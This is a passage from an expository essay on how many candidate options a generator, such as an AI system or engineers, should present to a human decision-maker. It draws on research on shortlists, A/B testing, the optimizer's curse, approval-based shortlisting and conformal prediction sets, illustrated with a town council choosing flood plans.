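| Poor | 25% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Neutral | 50% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Rich | 75% | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The best exponents are all above the square-root rule's 0.5, at least partly because the fit includes small budgets, for which one coin per supplier is best. Players tried too few suppliers in the poor market and too many in the rich one, perhaps because they thought both markets were more ordinary than they were, as the researchers also suggest. Players who had just come from a poor market tried too many suppliers, and those who had just come from a rich one tried too few. Within a market, players moved closer to the best strategy with practice.

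They also tended to split their coins equally among the suppliers they tried, though an uneven split would usually have been better. Equal shares may have been easier to compare. In rounds where the best strategy was to skip some suppliers, players' results were 8.7% below the optimum in the poor market and about 2.5% below it in the other two. Once the apricots were revealed, players nearly always took the best supplier they had tried (96% of rounds), so most of the loss came from how they had spent their coins.

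These players showed no sign of choice overload, and with large budgets they tried more suppliers than they should have. But the game differed from a council meeting in ways that made long lists easier to handle. Trying a supplier took no setup time, players had no fallback option that might have led them to give up, and every result was simply good or bad. Because players could spend only whole coins, the game also couldn't test whether five options are best when time is very short. Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote describe their predictions as untested.

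### When a quick look is enough

Studying each option briefly works best when the options worth finding are easy to recognise. Suppose one outline in 20 is outstanding and the rest are much the same. If three minutes are enough to spot an outstanding outline, a council with an hour can read 20 and has a 64% chance of finding one. If it spends 12 minutes on each of five outlines, the chance is 23%. But if spotting an outstanding outline takes 12 minutes, reading 20 for three minutes each won't help the council find one.

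In *A/B Testing*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) work out when such light testing is worthwhile. Companies such as Microsoft test product changes by showing them to some users and comparing the results with those of other users. A company has a limited number of users to test on and more ideas than it can test thoroughly. It adopts every idea that looks better than the current product.

A test with n users has an error proportional to 1/√n, so it can reliably pick out only ideas whose effects are several times larger than that error. How much value a smaller test loses depends on how much of the total comes from ideas with very large effects, which the tail index γ describes. For small tests, value is roughly proportional to n^((1/γ − 1)/2).

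| Tail index γ | Value of a test with half the users | Value of two half-size tests, compared with one full test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35% | 0.71 times |
| 0.33 | 50% | the same |
| 0.4 | 59% | 1.19 times |
| 0.5 | 71% | 1.41 times |

The dividing line is therefore a tail index of one third. Above that, the tail is heavier and the company should run small tests of many ideas, because most of the value lies in a few successes that even a small test will reveal. Below it, the company should test fewer ideas thoroughly. De Treville and colleagues estimated an index of 0.4 for venture capital, which favors many small tests, but their margin of error extends almost to one third.

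Azevedo and colleagues estimated the tail from about 1,500 tests on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and put γ between 0.5 and 1. They concluded that the typical test, with about 20 million users, was larger than it needed to be. Bing's engineers were screening out some ideas before testing, and the researchers estimated that dropping this filter alone would let the company run 20% more tests. The published version (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) also concludes that very heavy tails favour testing more ideas, possibly with smaller tests.

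There are good reasons not to apply the Bing result directly to the council. A technical fault in a test can look like a huge success and make the tail seem heavier than it is. The researchers chose their data to limit this problem, and they warn against applying the result to other settings. In their model, a test has no setup cost and the company can adopt every good idea it finds. The council can hire only one contractor, so a second outstanding outline adds little to the first, which is a reason to read fewer outlines than the Bing result suggests.

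The opposite advice applies when quality is normally distributed and the reviewer has a good fallback. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) shows that the first few users in a test then add almost no value, because so little evidence is very unlikely to change the company's decision. Suppose the average outline is one standard deviation worse than leaving the river as it is. After reading one outline for five minutes, the council would prefer it to the status quo only 4% of the time. The paper's formula values this reading at 0.010 standard deviations and a ten-minute reading at 0.025. Doubling the time more than doubles the value, so the council shouldn't divide its time among too many outlines.

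In the hour-long example without setup time, a fallback this good cuts the best number of outlines from 10 or 11 to five or six. With more outlines than that, the council rarely learns enough about any of them to give up the status quo. A heavy tail would raise the number again, but only if the council could recognise an exceptional outline after reading it for a few minutes.

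## When the generator that picks the options is fallible or misaligned

So far, we have considered only the council's mistakes in judging outlines. The engineers also rank the outlines with some error before they choose which k to show, and they may not want what the council wants.

### How two imperfect judges can beat one

Donahue and colleagues, whose doctor picked a label from an algorithm's shortlist, measure a judge's error by counting the pairs of options that the judge puts in the wrong order. Suppose there are three outlines: the best, the middle and the worst. The ranking "best, worst, middle" has one wrong pair, and "worst, middle, best" has three. In their main model, the probability of a ranking is proportional to

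e^(−φ × number of wrong pairs)

where φ is the judge's accuracy. At φ = 1, each additional wrong pair makes a ranking 2.7 times less likely, and a judge puts the best of three outlines first 66.5% of the time.

Suppose the engineers and the council both have an accuracy of 1 and make their mistakes independently. The council then ends up with the best outline 66.5% of the time if the engineers show only their favourite, and also if they show all three. If they show their top two, the possible lists are:

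| Outlines on the list | How often | Chance that the council picks the best |
|---|---|---|
| Best and middle | 66.5% | 73.1% |
| Best and worst | 24.5% | 84.4% |
| Middle and worst | 9.0% | 0% |

Overall, the council picks the best outline 69.3% of the time. The engineers sometimes drop the best outline, but more often they remove a weaker one that the council might have chosen. Still, the gain from showing a second outline is small. If only the best outline has any value and the second takes 10 minutes to read, showing the second is worthwhile only when getting the best one is worth more than 361 minutes of the council's time.

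To prove that a list of two always helps when both judges are equally accurate, Donahue and colleagues pair good events with bad ones. In a good event, the council picks the best outline although the engineers ranked another one first. In a bad event, the engineers ranked the best outline first but the council picks another. Swapping the best outline with the engineers' first choice in both rankings turns a good event into a bad one. This matches each good event with exactly one bad event, so there are equally many of each, and the list helps only if the good events are more likely.

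With a list of two, the engineers rank the best outline second in every good event, so the trade corrects one wrong pair in their ranking. It also moves the best outline down in the council's ranking, which adds at least one wrong pair there. Both judges are equally accurate, so a wrong pair lowers the probability equally in either ranking, and the bad event is never more likely than its partner. If the engineers rank the outlines "worst, best, middle" and the council ranks them correctly, the trade raises the total number of wrong pairs from two to four, which makes the bad event 7.4 times less likely than the good one. Altogether, the good events in this example have a probability of 18.64% and the bad ones 15.87%, a gain of 2.8 points.

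This proof covers only lists of two, because on a longer list the best outline can be third or lower and the trade can correct several of the engineers' wrong pairs. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to every list longer than one outline and shorter than the whole pool.

### When one judge is more accurate

The gain disappears quickly when the two judges differ in accuracy. The formulas of Donahue and colleagues give these chances of choosing the best of three outlines when the council alone would succeed 66.5% of the time:

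| One shown (engineers decide) | Two shown | Three shown (council decides) | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.6% | 66.5% | 3 |
| 60% | 67.0% | 66.5% | 2 |
| 66.5% | 69.3% | 66.5% | 2 |
| 70% | 70.3% | 66.5% | 2 |
| 80% | 72.5% | 66.5% | 1 |

A list of two is best only when the engineers' success rate is between about 59% and 70%. If they are right 80% of the time, asking the council to choose between two outlines lowers the success rate by 7.5 points. The range narrows as the engineers and the council improve. When the council alone is right 87% of the time, a second outline does harm once the engineers are more than about one point better.

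The order of the two judges also matters. In the last row of the table, the better judge draws up the list and the pair succeeds 72.5% of the time. Swapping their roles raises this to 78.0%. Donahue and colleagues explain that a fairly accurate generator already puts the best option on the list nearly every time, so making it more accurate helps little, whereas a more accurate reviewer is more likely to pick the best option from the list.

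Under this model, showing a single option becomes the better choice as AI systems become better judges than the people who review their work. But the model assumes there is one correct ranking of the options, which the AI and the reviewer are both trying to find, so there is still a case for showing several options when priorities are unknown.

### Anchoring

Anchoring reduces the gain. Donahue and colleagues model it with a weight between 0 and 1. At 0, the council's rankings scatter around the correct order, and at 1 they scatter around whatever order the engineers presented. In between, the model counts wrong pairs against both orders and takes a weighted average. With three outlines and an accuracy of 1 on both sides, the chance of choosing the best is:

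| Weight on the engineers' ranking | One shown | Two shown | Three shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 69.3% | 66.5% |
| 0.25 | 66.5% | 66.1% | 62.9% |
| 0.5 | 66.5% | 62.4% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 55.2% | 51.1% |

A fully anchored council has no information of its own, so it only adds random mistakes to those of the engineers. Donahue and colleagues prove that it does worse than the engineers alone for any list longer than one and shorter than the whole pool, however accurate either side is. This is because the trade between good and bad events still corrects the engineers' ranking but no longer makes the council's ranking less likely. The council's idea of the right order changes along with the engineers' ranking.

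With partial anchoring, a gain is possible only if the weight is small or the list is short. In the three-outline example, the gain disappears once the weight exceeds about 0.22. Donahue and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with five options, and suggest that the best list for an anchored reviewer may contain just one option.

A generator can therefore weaken anchoring by showing its options in random order and without scores, and the council can rank the outlines before it hears the engineers' opinion. Random order conflicts with the earlier advice to put the most promising options first, before reviewers tire. It seems better for a list of three, which the council will certainly finish, but with a list of 20 the council may never reach the best outline unless the engineers put it near the top. Random order doesn't help if the council and the engineers rely on the same flawed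 information, such as a contractor's own brochure, because they will make the same mistakes anyway.

### When a misaligned generator helps

Song and colleagues consider a generator that ranks options differently from the reviewer. In their example, Alice has three routes. She recognises the best one 90% of the time and confuses it with the second best the other 10%. A navigation app that shared her preferences would show her the top two, and she would choose wrongly 10% of the time. An app that preferred the third route to the second would show her the first and third, and she would always choose correctly.

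In the model with three outlines and equal accuracy, the engineers' own order of preference has a large effect:

| Order that the engineers' rankings scatter around | Chance that the council picks the best from two |
|---|---|
| Best, worst, middle | 74.0% |
| Best, middle, worst (the council's own order) | 69.3% |
| Middle, best, worst | 56.2% |
| Middle, worst, best | 25.5% |

Song and colleagues prove that when only one option has value, the most helpful generator ranks that option first and the others in the reverse of the decision-maker's order. Disagreement between the two about which option is best always makes the outcome worse.

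The result is less useful when the runner-up is also good. In the three-outline example, if the worst outline is worth nothing, the misaligned engineers in the first row help the council more than aligned ones only when the middle outline is worth less than about 42% of the best. Above that, the council loses more by ending up with the worst outline than it gains by avoiding the middle one. For longer rankings, Song and colleagues similarly find that misalignment hurts when the reviewer is very inaccurate or when the disagreement is about options near the top. It helps when one option is far more valuable than those in dispute, the reviewer is reasonably accurate and the disputed options are far apart in her ranking. Flood plans that reach a council are probably close in value, so the engineers shouldn't distort their list in the hope of helping.

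One list may also have to serve many reviewers. Song and colleagues used about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi to simulate each person choosing from five kinds and from a fixed menu of three. Once the simulated diners were accurate enough, the menu helped a smaller share of them, because a person who can reliably find her favourite among five does worse if the menu omits it. When each reviewer values only her favourite, showing exactly the set of everyone's favourites helps them all, provided that set leaves out at least one option. The number of distinct favourites is then a natural choice of k.

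### Pairs of language models

In *Benefits to Agentic Heterogeneity in Compositional Decision Making*, Shahkar, Song and colleagues apply the same idea to any pair of agents in which one shortens the list and the other decides. They prove that the pair does better than either agent alone when the two agents wrongly rank different sets of options above the best one and those sets are the same size. Each agent then tends to filter out options that the other wrongly favours.

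They tested this with six open-source language models on multiple-choice questions. One model passed on the three of four answers it considered most likely, and another chose among them. Most mixed pairs did worse than the better model alone. The pairs that gained tended to combine models of similar accuracy, with the stronger one making the final choice, as the theory predicts. On questions where both models were about equally likely to be right, pairs tended to gain when the models favoured different wrong answers and to lose when they favoured the same wrong answer.

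When a model chose from its own shortlist, its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every subject. This is a mild test, since the shortlist left out only one of four answers and no people took part. Still, it suggests that for a shortlist to help, the generator needs different weaknesses from the reviewer's, and that such generators are harder to find than the theory might imply.

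### Why the best of a large pool disappoints

The engineers may also give the council a score for each outline. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that if people choose the option with the highest estimated value, its true value will on average be lower than the estimate. An option may rank first partly because it is good and partly because the error in its estimate is favorable. In their example, quoted on a forum page called *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. In a correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ more.

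It grows with the size of the pool. Suppose the engineers' errors are as large as the real differences between outlines, and both are normally distributed. In standard deviations of true quality above the average outline, the top-scoring outline has:

| Outlines in the pool (n) | Estimated quality | True quality | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
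| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

A bigger pool yields a better outline, but the exaggeration in the top score grows just as fast. Suppose leaving the river alone is as good as an outline two standard deviations above average. With 100 outlines, a council that trusted the top score would build, although on average it would be better off doing nothing.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves estimates towards the average, as the council did with its own noisy estimates in the last section. In the table, this means halving every estimate. Less reliable estimates move further, so the correction can change which outlines make the list. For example, an outline that scores 15 points above average, with an error half as large as the real spread, drops to 12. It overtakes the last section's example, which dropped from 20 to 10. Without the correction, the list tends to fill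 with the outlines that the engineers know least about.

The curse is a reason to check the scores more closely, but it gives little reason to show more options. If the council judges perfectly, a second outline adds about 0.26 standard deviations when the engineers choose from 10. The gain rises to about 0.31 when they choose from 1,000, because the top scores in a larger pool are closer together. Both gains are well below the 0.56 that a second outline adds when the engineers can't rank the outlines at all.

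### Three options or six

Extra options help decision-makers who choose well but can hurt those who choose badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024) study a search in which an algorithm proposes several promising but distinct experiments and an expert chooses which to run. They simulated experts of varying skill on a standard test problem, first with three proposals per round and then with six. Most found good solutions faster with six, and only the expert who always picked the worst proposal did slightly worse.

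The expected best of k explains the direction of both results. If the proposals were random draws, going from three to six would, on average, raise the best by 0.42 standard deviations and lower the worst by the same amount. An expert who picked at random would be unaffected. The simulation probably makes longer lists look better than they are, because it ignored the effort of reading them and assumed that an expert's accuracy didn't fall as the list grew. Savage and del Rio Chanona expect people to reason less well about larger sets.

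### Options that the generator leaves out

A longer list is a good remedy for random mistakes but a poor one for a generator that consistently undervalues the best option. Suppose there are ten outlines and the engineers' accuracy, φ, is 0.5. A formula that Shahkar and colleagues use gives the chance that the best outline is on the list:

| Outlines shown | Engineers agree that it is the best | Engineers consider it the worst |
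|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.6% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 92.4% | 7.6% |
| 9 | 99.6% | 60.4% |

If the engineers share the council's goals, a list of five outlines nearly always includes the best one. If they oppose the best outline, even a list of nine of the ten outlines often omits it. The council can't tell from the list which case it is in. The next section covers prediction sets, which choose k so that the list includes the best option at a target rate.

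It can change how the list is put together instead. With room for three outlines, the chance of including the best one is:

| How to fill the three places | Engineers agree that it is the best | Engineers consider it the worst |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers' top three | 78.2% | 2.4% |
| Their top two and a random one from the rest | 68.2% | 13.5% |
| Their top two and a second firm's first choice | 78.0% | 40.3% |

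Here the second firm shares the council's goals, is as accurate as the engineers and makes independent mistakes. The random place is worth having only if the council thinks there is at least a 47% chance that the engineers rank the best outline last. Including the second firm's choice does almost no harm when the engineers are sound and helps far more when they aren't.

None of these lists, however long, can include an outline that nobody produced. Savage and del Rio Chanona partly solved this problem by letting experts add their own designs before the search began. In their trials with six chemical engineering students, one participant still wished for a way to reject every option. Another picked a proposal they expected to be poor just to stop the algorithm from suggesting it again.

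## Fitting the number to how spread out the candidates are

A wide spread among the candidates can justify a shorter or a longer list. If the engineers can tell from their scores that one outline is far better than the rest, the council gains almost nothing from reading the others. If the engineers expect the outlines to differ greatly but can't tell which are good, the council needs to read several to have a chance of finding an outstanding one.

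### When spread shortens the list and when it lengthens it

Suppose the engineers estimate each outline's quality in points and have already corrected the estimates for the optimizer's curse. Each point is worth 5 minutes of the council's time, and an outline takes 10 minutes to read. The engineers can show only the leader, or they can add the runner-up and let the council pick the better of the two. If the runner-up's estimate is g points behind and each estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation e, the second outline adds on average

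s × φ(g/s) − g × Φ(−g/s) points, where s = √2 × e.

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ(−g/s) is the probability that the runner-up is really the better outline.

| Runner-up's gap behind the leader (points) | Value of the second outline, error of 10 points (minutes) | Value of the second outline, error of 20 points (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 56 |
| 10 | 10 | 35 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 20 |
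| 30 | 0.4 | 10 |

The second outline is less valuable when the gap (the known spread) is wider and more valuable when the error (the unknown spread) is larger. With an error of 10 points, the second outline is worth reading if it is no more than 10 points behind the first. With an error of 20 points, it is worth reading if it is up to about 30 points behind.

Only differences among the top-ranked outlines should affect how many the council reads. Adding twenty hopeless outlines at the bottom increases the overall spread but shouldn't change that number.

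When the decision-maker's priorities are unknown, the more the options differ on each criterion, the more of them are worth showing. The town's plans A, B and C differ widely in protection and cheapness, and at stakes of 100 minutes the engineers should show all three. If A instead scored 7.5 on protection and 6.5 on cheapness, C scored the reverse, and B scored 7 on both, showing only B would lose the council at most 6.7% of the value of its best plan, whatever its priorities. The total loss, including reading time, would be at most 16.7 minutes, while reading two plans would take 20 minutes. If the engineers knew that the council weighed both criteria equally, B would be enough in either case.

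### Rules that turn scores into a number

The table suggests a margin rule, which shows every candidate whose estimated score is close enough to the leader's. Another rule cuts the list at a gap in the scores. *Approval-Based Shortlisting* (Lackner and Maly, 2022) compares such rules for elections in which each voter approves any number of candidates and a candidate's score is its number of approvals. In the paper's example, ten voters give eight candidates 10, 10, 9, 8, 6, 3, 3 and 0 approvals.

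| Rule | Candidates shown |
|---|---|
| Top three, plus any tied with the third | 3 |
| More than half of the leader's score | 5 |
| Cut at the largest gap | 5 |
| Cut at the first gap of two or more votes | 4 |
| Cut at the first gap of two or more votes, but show about three at most | 3 |

Cutting at the largest gap is fragile. One more vote for the sixth candidate would move the largest gap down the list, so the rule would show seven candidates instead of five.

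Cutting at the first sufficiently large gap has a different weakness, which is that it can keep poor candidates when scores fall gradually. If ten outlines score 70, 66, 62 and so on down to 34, a rule that requires a gap of 5 points shows all ten, even though the last is 36 points behind the leader. The minimum gap also has to be larger than chance differences between equally good candidates. Lackner and Maly calculate that with 100 voters, it must be at least 12 votes to keep the probability of a chance difference that large below 10%.

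A margin rule avoids the chain of small steps, but it needs a cap because it doesn't account for how many candidates are within the margin. Suppose the error is 10 points and all ten outlines have the same estimate. All are within the margin, but each outline after the third adds less than 10 minutes of value, so the list should stop at three.

A cap can let near-copies crowd out different candidates, and near-copies are common when an AI system writes many plans. If the list has two places and the best plan appears twice, the copy pushes out the second-best plan. Lackner and Maly show that margin and gap rules without a cap avoid this, because a copy joins the list without displacing anything. A generator that uses a cap should remove near-duplicates first.

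When the spread is across criteria, the generator can instead add options until it meets a target regret, as Wang and colleagues do. With a target of 15%, the original town needs two plans, and the version with similar plans needs one.

### Comparing the rules on real votes

Lackner and Maly tested the rules on published nomination votes from the Hugo Awards for science fiction. Voters nominate up to five works in each category, and a larger group then picks the winner from a shortlist. For 78 such contests from 2018 to 2021, the researchers recorded the average length of each rule's list and how often the list included the winner.

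| Rule | Average length | Lists that included the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Top seven, plus ties | 7.21 | 100% |
| The same, but cut earlier at a gap of 27–30% of voters | 7.05 | 100% |
| Top six, plus ties | 6.09 | 98.7% |
| The same, but cut earlier at a gap of 27–30% of voters | 5.96 | 98.7% |

Using the gap removed 12 works from the 78 lists of seven without losing a winner. At 10 minutes per option, that would save a reviewer about a minute and a half per decision. The real saving may be smaller, because the researchers tried many gap sizes on the same 78 contests and reported the best.

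The margin rule also came close to the best combination of length and accuracy when the margin was a share of the leader's score. It did better than requiring approval from a fixed share of all voters, because the leader's score varied a lot between categories.

The Hugo data may make short lists look better than they are. A work could win only if it was on the real shortlist, which usually had six places, generally filled by works with many votes. All 78 winners were among the seven works with the most votes in their category. If the real shortlist had left out a strong work in tenth place, a rule that correctly included it would have got no credit.

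### When the scores are poor

Lackner and Maly also ran simulations in which they knew the best candidate. In each one, 100 voters considered 30 candidates and approved each with a probability equal to its quality. The researchers then added noise by moving all the approval probabilities towards 50%.

When noise increased, cutting at the first gap of five votes gave much longer lists, which usually still included the best candidate. Noise pushes the scores together, so large gaps become rarer and the rule goes further down the ranking. Longer lists are appropriate here because noisier scores are a less reliable guide to which candidate is best. Cutting at the largest gap instead gave shorter lists as noise increased. The first-gap rule often showed more candidates than necessary, however, so the researchers recommend combining it with a cap on list length.

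None of the rules worked well when voters were biased. In a second set of simulations, some voters were biased against about half of the candidates, always including the best one, and approved them at half the normal rate. If half of the voters are biased, a candidate that 95 out of 100 would otherwise approve gets only about 71 votes and ranks below an unaffected candidate with a quality of 75%. The bias can't be detected from the scores, and no rule lengthened its list in response. Lackner and Maly found that a list of fixed length worked best here, because its length doesn't depend on the misleading score differences among the top candidates.

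The engineers can allow for random error if they know how large it is. Suppose the outlines' true quality has a standard deviation of 14 points, and the runner-up's raw score is 20 points behind the leader's. Correcting for the optimizer's curse shrinks the gap, and it shrinks more when the scores are less reliable. At 5 minutes per point, the results are:

| Error in the raw scores (points) | Gap after correction (points) | Value of the second outline (minutes) |
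|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 | 0.6 |
| 14 | 10 | 10 |
| 28 | 4 | 26 |

Engineers who underestimate the error in their scores show too few outlines. If they believe the error is 7 points when it is 28, they will show one outline and leave out a second that would be worth more than twice the time the council would spend reading it. If the scores contain no information, the corrected gaps between them disappear, and the best number to show is the same as for outlines drawn at random. Engineers can estimate the error by comparing their past scores with how councils judged the same outlines after reading them.

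### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction uses this kind of comparison with past cases to give a guarantee. It produces a prediction set, a list whose length varies from case to case but which includes the right answer at a chosen rate. This rate is called the coverage. Suppose an algorithm gives every possible label for a medical record a probability, and a hospital wants lists that miss the right label no more than 10% of the time. The basic method has four steps:

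1. Collect past records whose right labels are known and which the algorithm did not see in training. Suppose there are 99 of these calibration records.
2. Score each record as 1 minus the probability that the algorithm gave to the right label. A high score means that the algorithm did not expect the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold. With n records and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose it is 0.85.
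4. For each new record, list every label with a score of 0.85 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 15%.

The number of options shown, k, rises when the algorithm is unsure. If it gives one label a 90% probability and divides the rest among others, the doctor sees only that label. If it gives three labels probabilities of 45%, 30% and 20%, she sees all three.

The guarantee depends on the new record coming from the same source as the old ones. The score of its right label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions among the 99 calibration scores. In 90 of those positions it is no higher than the threshold, so the right label is on the list at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the algorithm is poor or its probabilities are inaccurate, though a poor algorithm usually produces longer lists.

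The guarantee holds only on average over all records. Coverage could be 99% on the easier half and 81% on the harder half and still average 90%, although the doctor probably needs more help with the harder half. A list can also be empty if no label reaches 15%, in which case the hospital can show the doctor every label.

### Why coverage is not enough

A list that includes the right answer helps only if the reviewer then picks it. Her accuracy is the coverage multiplied by her chance of choosing the right answer when it is on the list. Raising the coverage makes the lists longer, which tends to lower that chance. Suppose a doctor performs as follows:

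| Coverage | Average list length | Picks the right label when it is listed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8 | 70% | 69% |
| 95% | 4 | 82% | 78% |
| 90% | 2.5 | 88% | 79% |
| 80% | 1.5 | 94% | 75% |

The hospital should choose 90% coverage for this doctor, though 99% sounds safer. A doctor who is less distracted by wrong labels would do better with longer lists.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, find the best threshold by testing different ones on real people. A calibration set of 120 cases allows only 120 different thresholds, but testing each separately would still take many answers. To reduce that number, they assume that a person who picks the right answer from a list would also have picked it from any shorter list that contained it, and that a person who misses the right answer on a list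 would also have missed it on a longer one.

Under this assumption, one answer gives information about many thresholds. If someone picks the right label from a list of five, she would also have succeeded with every stricter threshold that kept the label and failed with every one that removed it. Testing the middle threshold first therefore settles at least about half of the others, and about seven answers can give results for all 120. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because the same person can't see the same case for the first time with two different lists. But on average, people in the study were more accurate with shorter lists that included the right answer, unless the images were very easy.

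In the study, 2,751 people made 194,407 choices about 1,200 images from 16 categories. Without help, they were right 76% of the time, and the algorithm alone was right 84.8% of the time. Thresholds tuned on people's answers gave better results than those from an earlier method that relied on a formula for how people choose.

The study also compared a strict version, in which people had to choose from the list, with a lenient version, in which they could also select "Other" and give a different label. People were more accurate with the strict version at every threshold in the useful range. This suggests that people are not very good at telling when a list has left out the right answer.

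Strict lists can also cause errors by people who would have been right on their own. If the list omits the right label in 10% of cases and the doctor would have got three quarters of those right on their own, the system causes an error in 7.5% of all cases. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a method for keeping the rate of such errors below a limit the designer chooses. Using data from two studies with people, they found a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm.

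It is also unclear how a reviewer who can ignore the list should use it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best use of a prediction set is underdefined, and contrasts sets with calibrated probabilities, which match how often each answer is right. With a cut-off of 15%, a doctor sees the same two labels whether the algorithm gives them 50% and 45% or 80% and 16%. If she slightly prefers the second label, she should probably keep her view in the first case and reconsider in the second, but she can't tell from the list which case she is in.

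### Do varying lists help people?

The clearest evidence in favour comes from Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and to either no help, the algorithm's top three answers, or a prediction set. They matched the coverage of the sets to that of the top three as closely as they could. The participants did not see the algorithm's probabilities or its ranking.

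| Task | Possible answers | Algorithm's accuracy alone | Average length of the prediction sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 |
| Name the emotion in an online comment | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 |
| Classify a name in a sentence | 20 | 91.1% | 1.82 |

In all three tasks, people shown prediction sets were more accurate than people shown a fixed list of three answers, and the differences were statistically significant and medium-sized. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. When the researchers lengthened the sets to an average of 2.77 answers, with the same target coverage, accuracy fell to 56.9%. Most of the benefit came from sets that contained a single answer.

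The gain may have come from the varying length, which tells people how sure the algorithm is, from the sets being shorter on average than three answers, or from both. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. A comparison with fixed lists of two answers would have helped. The algorithm alone beat people with prediction sets on emotions and names, so if accuracy were all that mattered, the best k in those tasks would have been one.

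People classified names significantly faster with the sets than with either alternative, but in the emotion task people without help were fastest. A list that varies in length can therefore help people choose correctly without saving them time.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) got a more mixed result in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Each of 600 participants labelled 16 photos, choosing from up to 1,000 labels. Participants saw no predictions, the algorithm's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a prediction set with 95% coverage. Four of the photos were ordinary, and the researchers had degraded the other 12 with effects such as blur, snow and frost.

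On ordinary photos, people with prediction sets were less accurate than people who saw the top answers with probabilities. On degraded photos, the sets gave some advantage, especially when they were small. These results probably differ from Cresswell and colleagues' partly because Zhang and colleagues' fixed lists came with probabilities. On ordinary photos the probabilities were reliable, so people could see how sure the algorithm was without a list of varying length. On degraded photos the probabilities became misleading, while the sets grew longer and kept good coverage, though that coverage was no longer guaranteed.

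The sets could also become too long to be useful. Even on ordinary photos, about 17% contained more than 15 labels. Guaranteeing coverage doesn't limit the reviewer's effort, so a generator still needs a cap on set size, and it loses the guarantee when the cap applies. Participants were willing to pay roughly the same for each kind of help, so asking reviewers which they prefer may not reveal which one works.

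### Plans that have no single right answer

All of these experiments used tasks with a known right answer. The town's flood plans have none, since one council could prefer plan A and another plan C without either being wrong. Song and colleagues note that work on choosing such sets generally doesn't consider several reviewers whose preferences differ. The engineers would have to decide what counts as success before they could check a list of flood plans, whereas a hospital can check whether its list included the right label.

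A list could count as successful if it includes the plan that the council would have chosen after reading every candidate. Calibration would then require past decisions in which a council read them all, which is the work that a short list is supposed to avoid. The method needs at least nine such decisions for an error rate of 10%, and at least 19 for 5%. With fewer, the cutoff falls beyond the end of the sorted scores, and the method can guarantee the error rate only by showing the whole pool.

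Even nine decisions give a weak guarantee. Coverage averages 90% over all the sets of nine that the engineers might have collected, but any one set has a 13% chance of giving a true coverage below 80%. With 99 decisions, that chance is below 1%. Few towns make even nine comparable decisions about flood defences. Records from other towns, or from an earlier version of the AI system that writes the plans, may not resemble the new case closely enough for the guarantee to hold.

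For open-ended plans, a margin rule with a cap is therefore more practical than a prediction set. The engineers would remove near-duplicates, correct the scores for error, and keep the plans within the margin, up to the cap. This doesn't guarantee that the best plan is on the list. If the scores are biased against one kind of plan, a list from a second source protects better than a wider margin.

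## Fitting the number to the stakes

When the council had an hour and needed five minutes to understand each outline, the best list had five. Some decisions deserve more than an hour of review, though many deserve less. If the council can also decide how long to spend, it has to choose the number of outlines and the study time for each together.

The capacity model of Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote gives the quality of the council's pick for any combination of the two. Suppose again that ten minutes of study give an estimate whose error is as large as the spread. If the council reads k outlines and studies each for t minutes after the five minutes of setup, then

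net gain = (value of one standard deviation) × (expected best of k) ÷ √(1 + 10/t) − k × (5 + t)

All quantities are in minutes, and the net gain is relative to accepting one outline unread. The value of one standard deviation depends on both the stakes and how much the options vary. For example, it is 60 minutes if hiring a good contractor instead of an average one would save the council an hour.

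| Value of one standard deviation (minutes) | Best number of outlines | Study of each, after setup (minutes) | Total review time (minutes) | Net gain, best list | Net gain, 5 outlines | Net gain, 10 outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 3 | 24 | 0.4 | −6 | −32 |
| 120 | 4 | 6 | 44 | 32 | 31 | 9 |
| 240 | 6 or 7 | about 9 | 85 or 94 | 125 | 122 | 117 |
| 480 | 10 or 11 | 12 | 173 or 184 | 375 | 333 | 375 |
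| 960 | 16 or 17 | about 16 | 336 or 348 | 994 | 794 | 956 |

In the first row, the council spends 24 minutes reviewing to gain quality worth slightly more than 24 minutes. If a standard deviation of quality is worth less than about 59 minutes, the council should accept an outline unread. It should never read exactly two. Reading three gives 1.5 times the expected gain of reading two and takes 1.5 times as long, so whenever reading two is worthwhile, reading three has 1.5 times the net benefit.

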